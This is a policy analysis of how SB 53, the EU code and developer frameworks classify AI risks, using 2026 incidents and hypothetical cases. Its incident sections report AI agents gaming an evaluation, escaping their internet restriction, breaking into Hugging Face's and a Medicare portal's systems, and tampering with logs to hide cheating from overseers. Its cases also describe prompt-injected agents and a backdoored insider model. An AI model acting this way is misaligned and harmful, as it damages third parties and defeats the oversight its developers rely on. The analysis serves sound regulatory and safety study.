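The act doesn't say how much oversight is "meaningful" either. A person might approve every step an agent takes, receive alerts about a few steps, or set a goal in the morning and read the results at night. The first person supervises the agent in most cases, and the last probably doesn't. An employee who can stop an agent but has to follow hundreds of actions a minute is much harder to classify. This situation is common in companies that run many agents at once.

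The clause also leaves unclear whose oversight counts. A criminal who watches an agent closely and corrects its mistakes is supervising it in the ordinary sense, so closer supervision makes the attack less likely to fall under the definition. A court could avoid this result by counting only oversight that might prevent the harm, but the text doesn't contain that limit, and adding it would extend the clause to most AI-assisted cybercrime.

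The committee's September analysis is the closest thing to an official explanation. It attributes the danger to models' ability to work with "minimal or no human prompting", which suggests that giving an agent a short instruction doesn't count as supervising it. It doesn't discuss intent or explain how much oversight would be enough. The forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* sums up the whole clause as "autonomous crime", and the Future of Privacy Forum also paraphrases it without addressing intent or the amount of oversight needed.

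By early December 2026, there appeared to be no official guidance on these phrases, and the act makes it unlikely that any will come soon. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the act covers, but this review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General decide by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power. Developers therefore have to interpret the phrases themselves. The cautious choice is to assess attacks and crimes by the model's observable behavior, with and without a person in charge, because most of the safeguards would be the same.

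### What the definition leaves out

The act excludes four kinds of risk or loss:

- **Public information.** A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.
- **Federal activity.** Lawful activity of the federal government is exempt.
- **Other software.** Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count if the model did not materially contribute to it.
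- **Share prices.** A fall in the value of a company's equity isn't damage to property, so a stock market crash after an AI incident could not by itself meet the $1 billion threshold.

The exclusion for public information follows a recommendation from experts whom Newsom asked to study the subject. They advised legislators to concentrate on risks beyond those that people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. Google DeepMind and OpenAI may compare their models with rivals' models, but SB 53's comparison is stricter. Dangerous instructions from a rival's chatbot don't count as public information under the law, because they come from another foundation model. The exclusion also covers only what a model tells people, so it doesn't apply when an agent carries out an attack, even with well-known methods.

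The exclusion for other software adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution. The federal exemption matters more, because if a government agency lawfully uses a model in a military operation, the act does not cover the resulting risk, whatever its cause. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

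### What developers must do

The act applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, together with their affiliates.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies in response, its use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

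The act doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. A company can therefore group its risks by cause, as Google DeepMind does, or by capability, as OpenAI does, as long as it covers the kinds of catastrophic risk in the definition. This spares developers from rebuilding working systems to fit the statute, but it may also make a weak framework easier to comply with than an ambitious one.

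When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which the act defines separately, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

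Among the framework requirements, only the rules on internal use refer to misalignment, though not by name. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from the models its own staff use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The committee thought this particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. But SB 53 sets no minimum depth for the assessments, and the summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the assessments are.

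A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the act by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex coding model. The group said OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, which OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The dispute shows why a company might prefer vague promises, since others can test a precise commitment more easily.

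After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI asked that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had originally opposed the act, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The state sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case may not clarify SB 53, because its legal grounds are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But California's unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53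 could still become relevant.

### How the definition changed

Legislators changed how they sorted risks as they moved from SB 1047 to SB 53. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 defined "critical harm" mostly by type of harm. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had a separate list of "dangerous capabilities", according to the committee's earlier analysis, *SB 53* (July 2025). By September the legislature had moved this list into the definition of catastrophic risk and reworded it to describe conduct.

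| | SB 1047, June 2024 draft | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Number of incidents | One or several related incidents, for cyberattacks | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
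| CBRN weapons | Creation or use of a weapon | Ability to give expert-level help | Giving expert-level help |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure, whoever carries them out | Ability to conduct or assist in an attack | Attack without meaningful human oversight |
| Crimes | Serious or violent felonies by a model acting autonomously | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, without meaningful human oversight |
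| Evasion of control | Not listed | Ability to evade the developer or user | Evading the developer or user |
| Other harms | Any of comparable severity | None | None |

The cyberattack clause changed most. In July it covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" an attack, which fits misuse and misalignment equally well. The final version drops assistance and adds the condition about oversight, so it no longer covers most attacks in which people stay in charge. The committee's September analysis doesn't discuss this effect, and its examples of the danger still include a model that writes malware, as well as one that finds weaknesses on its own.

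The July version of the bill also came closer than the act to sorting risks by cause. It would have required developers to describe how they tested for risks from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading" control, which is nearly the division into accident, misuse and misalignment. Developers would therefore have had to say something about accidents. The enacted framework requirements refer only to capability thresholds and assessments. The committee's September analysis says that developers must explain whether risks arise "from misuse or model evasion", but the act contains no such requirement.

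Lowering the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 broadened the law, and the committee gives no reason for it. Most of the other late changes weakened the law. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made internal risk assessments confidential. The committee says these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

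SB 1047 would have gone much further than any version of SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Newsom vetoed it in 2024, he objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection matters for accidents because an unreliable model can do far more damage running a power grid than answering questions. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk still does not depend on where a model is used, and the act still applies only to developers of very large models.

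### New York's law and federal pre-emption

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. The California committee found that the two bills defined risks in similar ways, but the Future of Privacy Forum explains that New York's original text was stricter about release and narrower about causation. Unlike SB 53, it prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it, while SB 53 requires only a foreseeable and material risk. Conditions like New York's matter most for misuse, where a criminal's decision comes between the developer's work and the harm.

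Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, appears to follow SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk closely. If so, it has the same uncertainty about intent and oversight, and the same limited coverage of accidents and of cyberattacks that people direct.

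Congress could displace both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but had not done so by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Large developers would instead have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks under federal law. Both state laws are aimed at model developers, so a ban worded this way would probably cover them.

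A Senate draft went further in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A general duty of care could cover accidents that fall outside California's three kinds of conduct, depending on how Congress defined harm.

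Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

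## What happens when one incident fits several categories?

SB 53 and the EU code also require developers to report incidents to the authorities. The reporting categories differ from those in the risk definitions, so a developer may have to classify the same event twice. Three events that came to light in 2026 make good test cases. In two, OpenAI agents broke into another organisation's systems without being asked to. In the third, a wrong setting at Anthropic left filters against biological weapons switched off for eleven months.

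### The reporting duties

The EU deadlines come from the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. California's come from *Senate Bill 53* (2025), which lists four kinds of "critical safety incident".

| Rules | Event | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
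| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of model weights | The breach is enough | 5 days |
| EU | A person's death | Yes | 10 days |
| EU | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of model weights | Yes, death or bodily injury | 15 days |
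| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Yes, injury or damage, probably on a catastrophic scale | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days |

If a critical safety incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 shortens the deadline to 24 hours and requires the developer to inform a suitable authority, such as the police. Ordinary reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, while EU reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities.

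The EU reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and California's runs from when a developer discovers the incident. Neither sets a deadline for finding out. An EU signatory must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, and indirect involvement counts. Its first report covers the events, the harm and the response. It can leave the root cause for later reports, the last of which is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. This helps in cases of possible misalignment, where investigators may need weeks to work out what a model was trying to do. California requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

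The EU deadlines depend on the harm and not on its cause, except for the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. If hackers use a model to black out a city and a hospital patient dies, the five-day and ten-day deadlines both apply, as does the two-day deadline if the disruption is irreversible. The signatory must then meet the shortest of them. If an agent causes the same blackout by mistakenly overloading a power line, the five-day deadline no longer applies but the others still do. A signatory therefore doesn't have to determine whether the agent was mistaken or misaligned before it reports.

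SB 53's list mixes several kinds of category. The weights clause covers both theft and a model copying itself out. Loss of control is an outcome, and deception of the developer is close to a definition of misalignment. An ordinary accident would qualify only if it counted as a loss of control or a catastrophe.

The second kind of incident, harm from a catastrophic risk, is the hardest to interpret. On the most natural reading, the catastrophe must have happened, with harm above the act's threshold. A looser reading would also include smaller harm from an event that could have become catastrophic.

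The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so the injury requirements limit it too. If a criminal group stole the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon, the theft would not qualify until someone was hurt. In the EU, a signatory would have five days to report the theft after learning of it.

### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had records of more than 17,000 events but at first did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

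The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got around the restriction on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for answers to the test. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they also attacked OpenAI and could read 956 of its stored secrets.

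OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI's investigators to its agents. They linked the agents to the breach the next day and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident". Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' conduct as misaligned and the episode as a "warning shot". It named several causes. The agents had learned during training to cheat for higher scores, kept trying when tasks seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI had also not applied its usual monitoring and other protections to the test, and had responded too weakly to earlier signs of trouble.

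None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident came from those 198.

The agents' written reasoning is unusually direct evidence that this was misalignment. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to get the solution. Others called the activity unethical and refused to take part. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, at least some of the agents "knew" that their developer would object.

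The agents also made an ordinary mistake. Many already had the correct answer but continued the attack because they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's staff made an error too when, on June 27, they traced suspicious activity to the same evaluation and decided that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

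### The Medicare breach

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website about three weeks earlier, on June 19 Australian time. It had the innocuous task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

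OpenAI's security team told the government that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The team found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. The damage therefore seems to have been small, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

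The government was slow to learn of the breach. OpenAI had documented it internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent, according to Information Age. The government announced the breach publicly in late September, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

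OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) attributes the breach to models that accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI also apologises for its response.

This breach is harder to classify by cause than the one at Hugging Face. The agent kept trying after its first failure, which suggests misalignment but doesn't by itself show whether the agent recognised that it was crossing a boundary. If it mistook the portal's weakness for an ordinary way to request data, the breach was an accident.

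### Anthropic's missing filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms through which outside contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the lapse, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the logging that would have alerted reviewers to dangerous conversations.

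About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

Anthropic then used one of its models to search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have harmful as well as legitimate uses. This is reasonably good evidence against widespread abuse, but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker, because staff read only what the model had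 flagged as high risk.

The discovery also made Anthropic think that other lapses of this kind were more likely to exist. It raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". The public learned of the lapse on August 14, about four months after it ended.

Anthropic disclosed a second failure on the same platforms. After an outside tip in April, it confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Unlike the wrong setting, this failure involved people deliberately getting around a restriction, but it was misuse only if they meant harm.

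### Filing the events under each scheme

None of the frameworks officially classifies these events. The entries below are inferences from each framework's wording, and they classify each event by its nature, even if the harm was far below the framework's threshold.

| Scheme | Hugging Face breach | Medicare breach | Missing filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| By cause | Misalignment, made worse by human error | Misalignment or accident | Human error that made misuse easier; no known harm |
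| Google DeepMind | Cyber, in the misuse group; perhaps also stealth, in the misalignment group | Cyber, in the misuse group | CBRN, in the misuse group |
| Anthropic | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | No clear place | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Cybersecurity, with misalignment safeguards | Cybersecurity, with misalignment safeguards | Biological and chemical, with misuse safeguards |
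| OpenAI's governance framework and the EU code | Cyber offence and loss of control | Cyber offence; perhaps loss of control | CBRN |
| SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | Unsupervised cyberattack; evading control | Unsupervised cyberattack | Help with a weapon, had anyone received it |

Neither breach fits well in Google DeepMind's misuse group, because there was no malicious user. Screening customers for criminals would not have helped, while monitoring the agents could have prevented much of the harm. OpenAI's scheme fits the breaches better, since it also calls for safeguards against the model. But its rating gave limited warning of what happened, since GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity when it took part in the Hugging Face breach.

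The Hugging Face case is also a problem for Anthropic's scheme. thezvi considers it a clear example of misalignment in a high-stakes setting, but points out that Anthropic's threat model focuses on models that intend harm. The agents were trying to get test answers, and most of the damage to OpenAI's systems and training was incidental. An assessor who looked only for deliberate sabotage might have missed the danger.

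Whether people lost control depends on how strictly one reads the definition. OpenAI could still stop the evaluations, and did so soon after the alert on July 19. But for eleven days before that, it was not reliably directing agents that had gained internet access, because the people in charge didn't know what the agents were doing. OpenAI does not call this a loss of control, but says that today's capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

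Similar breaches can begin with different failures. In three cases described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models hacked real systems. They hadn't needed to break through a barrier to get online, because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. A configuration error can explain how a model reached the internet, but it doesn't settle whether the model's later actions were mistaken or misaligned.

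The configuration error on Anthropic's contractor platforms affected people instead of agents. It removed a safeguard against misuse but did not change the models' abilities or aims, and no one intended harm. The lapse looks like an accident when classified by cause, yet the risk it created was misuse. Every scheme that covers biological weapons includes that risk, but a developer that looked only for dangerous capabilities or malicious users would not have found the faulty setting.

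### Did the companies have to report them?

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the AI Office. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which reports OpenAI or Anthropic filed, and can only compare the known facts with the rules.

| Event | Known | EU report (inference) | SB 53 report (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
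| Hugging Face | OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on July 20 | Probably due by July 25, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly due, as deception of the developer |
| Medicare | OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12 | Possibly due by August 17, if the breach was serious | Probably not due |
| Missing filters | Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse | Probably not due, as a near miss | Not due |

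The EU duty is clearest for the Hugging Face incident. The main doubt is whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. OpenAI could not use that argument to exclude the whole incident, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. The chapter's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, and its definition of use includes a company's own use, so testing Sol internally with safeguards switched off would not exempt the breach.

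OpenAI may have had a reportable incident even earlier. On July 5 its staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. The chapter doesn't require the victim of a cybersecurity breach to be another organisation. If this breach was serious enough, and if the Act covers the models involved, the five-day reporting deadline was July 10, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

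It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the Medicare incident. The agent took non-public data from a government, but the known harm was small, and the model behind the agent may never have been on the market. The victim was also outside the EU. The reporting deadlines contain no geographical limit, but the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to effects on the EU market. If the duty applied, a report to the AI Office was due more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia on September 10.

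Neither breach injured anyone, which rules out SB 53's clauses on stolen weights and loss of control, and neither came close to the law's threshold for catastrophic harm. That leaves the clause on deception, and there is some evidence of deception in the Hugging Face case. According to OpenAI's technical report, models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator.

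SB 53 exempts deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exemption probably doesn't cover attempts to hide cheating from the company. It is harder to tell whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's talk of a "warning shot" suggests that it did, but the company could reply that the models were trying to protect a test score. If the incident qualified, the fifteen-day reporting period began when OpenAI discovered the deception, which may have been well after July 20. Nothing public suggests that the Medicare agent tried to deceive OpenAI, so that breach probably fell outside the act.

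Anthropic's missing filters come closest to what the EU chapter calls a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses have no separate reporting deadline, but signatories must reassess their framework if a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. The five-day rule probably does not cover the contractors' unauthorised access either, because it applies only to breaches that a model helped to cause, and here the models were the target.

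SB 53 has no category for near misses. It bans misleading statements but excuses those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. When Anthropic published its "very low" rating in February, the filters were off, but it did not yet know about the gap. One could still dispute whether the rating was reasonable, because the February assessment had not examined the contractor platforms.

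## Which risks fall between the categories?

The breaches and missing filters of 2026 fitted at least one category in most of the schemes, though sometimes poorly. Other events might not fit any. The seven hypothetical cases below differ in who or what causes the harm and in how it builds up.

1. **Supervised hackers.** Criminals use a model to black out a city and direct every step themselves.
2. **Hospital error.** Hundreds of hospitals use the same model to set drug doses. After an update it makes the same mistake in all of them. An agent that overloads a power line by mistake is a smaller case of this kind.
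3. **Hijacked agents.** A criminal plants hidden instructions on a popular web page. Agents that read the page follow them and empty their users' bank accounts.
4. **Disloyal insider.** An employee of an AI company secretly trains a model to obey that employee over everyone else.
5. **Manipulated officials.** A lobbyist orders a model to pose as an expert and deceive officials. In another version, a model that officials use as an adviser deceives them without anyone asking it to.
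6. **Small losses.** Bad advice from a popular model costs two million households $1,000 each.
7. **Clashing agents.** Agents from several companies trade electricity. Each works as its developer intended, but they react to one another's bids and cause a shortage.

The table applies each scheme's wording to these cases, and every entry is an inference. The total harm is assumed to be large enough to meet the scheme's threshold, so only the category is in doubt.

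| Case | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI | EU chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised hackers | Yes: cyber | Only in its compliance framework | Yes: cybersecurity | Yes: cyber offence | Probably not: people supervise the attack |
| Hospital error | No | No | No: it mentions accidents only for CBRN | Perhaps, as a further risk | Probably not |
| Hijacked agents | Only if the agents have dangerous cyber skills | Only in high-stakes settings | Perhaps, as theft under loss of control | Perhaps, as cyber offence | Probably: unsupervised theft |
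| Disloyal insider | Partly, through security controls | Yes: misalignment and automated research | Partly, through security controls | Partly, as an insider threat | Probably: the model evades its developer |
| Manipulated officials, on orders | Yes: manipulation (exploratory) | No threshold | Yes, but without tiers | Yes: manipulation | No |
| Manipulated officials, unprompted | Partly: same level, but with safeguards against misuse | Partly: misalignment | Yes, but without tiers | Probably: manipulation | Only if the model evades control or commits a listed crime |
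| Small losses | No | No | No | Perhaps, as a further risk | No |
| Clashing agents | No | No | No | Perhaps, as a further risk | Probably not |

None of the three developers covers the hospital error, the small losses or the clashing agents. In all three cases, nobody intends harm and no model pursues an aim of its own. The EU chapter covers them better because it includes a search for further risks.

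### Hackers who stay in charge

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) very probably excludes attacks in which hackers direct every step. The phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" comes before both cyberattacks and the listed crimes, so it limits both. The single "no" governs all three nouns, which suggests that any one of these kinds of meaningful human involvement takes an attack outside the clause, and hackers who direct every step provide all three.

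Another clause covers a model "evading the control" of its developer, but it probably doesn't cover this attack, because in a jailbreak it is the user who evades the developer's control. A prosecutor might argue that the clause applies because the hackers probably had to jailbreak the model, which made it do something its developer had tried to prevent. But if every jailbreak counted, the oversight condition would exclude hardly any attack that used a model with safeguards, and legislators would have had little reason to write it.

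It might also be possible to divide an attack into parts. Suppose the model breaks into a substation's computers while the hackers sleep. Nobody supervised that part, even though people planned the whole attack. This reading could bring many real attacks within the definition, since criminals use agents partly to avoid doing the work themselves. It doesn't bring in attacks that people supervise throughout.

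Published summaries differ on what the clause covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes it as covering "autonomous criminal activity". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* gives a wider set of examples, including a model "being used" to orchestrate attacks on power grids, and lists autonomous harm separately. The statute's wording supports the narrower reading, as does the legislature's decision to drop assistance with attacks from the July draft.

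The developers' own documents narrow this gap in practice. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, covers cyber offence. OpenAI's governance framework covers help that makes large attacks easier for malicious people, whether or not the model acts alone. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so California might be able to penalise a company that broke a promise about human-supervised attacks. The company could reply that the act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and that its promises about other risks were voluntary.

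Defenders of the narrow clause can point out that computer crime law already applies to the hackers, who are most obviously to blame. But prosecuting a hacker doesn't require the developer to test its next model, so this defense is weaker on prevention than on punishment. The legislature may also have chosen the condition deliberately, because attacks that a model carries out alone are new, while people have directed cyberattacks with other software for decades. That choice would fit poorly, though, with the legislature's stated concern about AI-enabled hacking in general.

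### Why accidents have the weakest coverage

The hospital error could injure thousands of patients in a day, but none of the three developers' schemes covers it. Google DeepMind defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", and its other risk category covers only models that are misaligned or skilled at AI research. Anthropic expects its misalignment threshold to apply eventually to systems in government and "other high-stakes settings", which could include hospitals, but the threshold concerns sabotage. Its August risk report also excludes honest mistakes. SB 53 probably excludes the error too, unless a court treats the wrong doses as a crime even without intent.

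Capability tests are unlikely to find the fault, because a model could pass every pharmacology exam and still misread the units in one supplier's records. The danger also depends on how the hospital uses the model's answer. The error may be a nuisance if a pharmacist checks each dose, but it could be fatal if a pump delivers the dose automatically.

The best reply to concerns about this gap is that other rules already deal with hospitals and power grids. Medical regulators approve many devices before doctors can use them. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include safety components in electricity supply and many AI-based medical devices. These rules require risk management, accuracy and human oversight, mainly from the company that provides the finished system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of these requirements, so they may not yet protect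 the patients in this case. Injured patients can also sue under product liability law. The EU's revised liability rules expressly treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

It makes sense to put most of the duty on whoever builds or operates the hospital system, because they can test it on real prescriptions and decide whether a person must check the result. The developer of the underlying model may not know that hospitals use it for dosing.

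This division of labour works less well when hundreds of hospitals depend on one model. A regulator may approve several dosing products separately without noticing that the same model runs all of them. A hospital might switch to a backup system that has the same fault. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* lists single points of failure among its systemic risks. The model's developer can often see such dependence best, so an EU signatory would have good reason to treat the error as a further systemic risk.

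Models similar to ones that have already passed are exempt from outside evaluation, which could weaken that protection. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, a critique from a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, objects that similar models can carry different risks depending on how, where and by whom they are used. In the hospital update, for example, a small change that has no effect on coding or biology tests could alter how the model reads a prescription.

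Regulators could also limit how often AI systems fail. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. He thinks future AI regulation should work towards similarly explicit limits. This approach suits accidents better than misuse, because testers can count a model's errors over many trials, while the number of biological attacks depends on how many people attempt them. But a general-purpose model has no equivalent of a flight hour. A useful limit would have to apply to a specific activity, such as a maximum number of errors per million prescriptions, and a medical regulator is better placed to set that limit than the people who write general AI frameworks.

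### Manipulation without measurable tiers

The EU chapter requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers for harmful manipulation, based on what a model can do. The public documents of the three large developers don't clearly meet this requirement.

When the code appeared in July 2025, Papadatos wrote that no company's framework comprehensively covered all four of the code's specified risks, and that Anthropic's did not address manipulation at all. Google DeepMind added a manipulation level two months later, and OpenAI adopted all four EU categories in May 2026. The criticism of coverage therefore applies less to OpenAI and Google DeepMind than it did, but the tiers remain a problem.

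OpenAI refers to a manipulation tier but never describes one. Anthropic's announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework lists cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. The omission is consistent with SB 53, which has no manipulation category. But Anthropic also intends the framework to meet "other regulatory requirements", and it has signed the EU code.

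Google DeepMind comes closer, with one level that models fall above or below, but it doesn't say how large a change in beliefs or behaviour must be to count. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold as exploratory and even its CBRN and cyber thresholds as qualitative. A qualitative description can support a measurable tier if the company links it to a test and a score, but that link is the part a public framework is most likely to omit.

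At least one developer has promised capability-based tiers for each systemic risk, in a framework hosted by METR (2025) that names manipulation as one of the four main risks. This weakens the argument that the subject is too new for tiers, although promising to define a tier is easier than designing a good test for it.

Researchers have also studied how to measure manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to conditions in which researchers steered a model explicitly or less directly. Afterwards, the study measured attitudes again and tested whether behaviour had changed. It also measured how well manipulative techniques work and how readily a model uses them, which it calls propensity. A developer could base a tier on results like these, for example on how much more a model changes people's decisions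 than the comparison group's material does.

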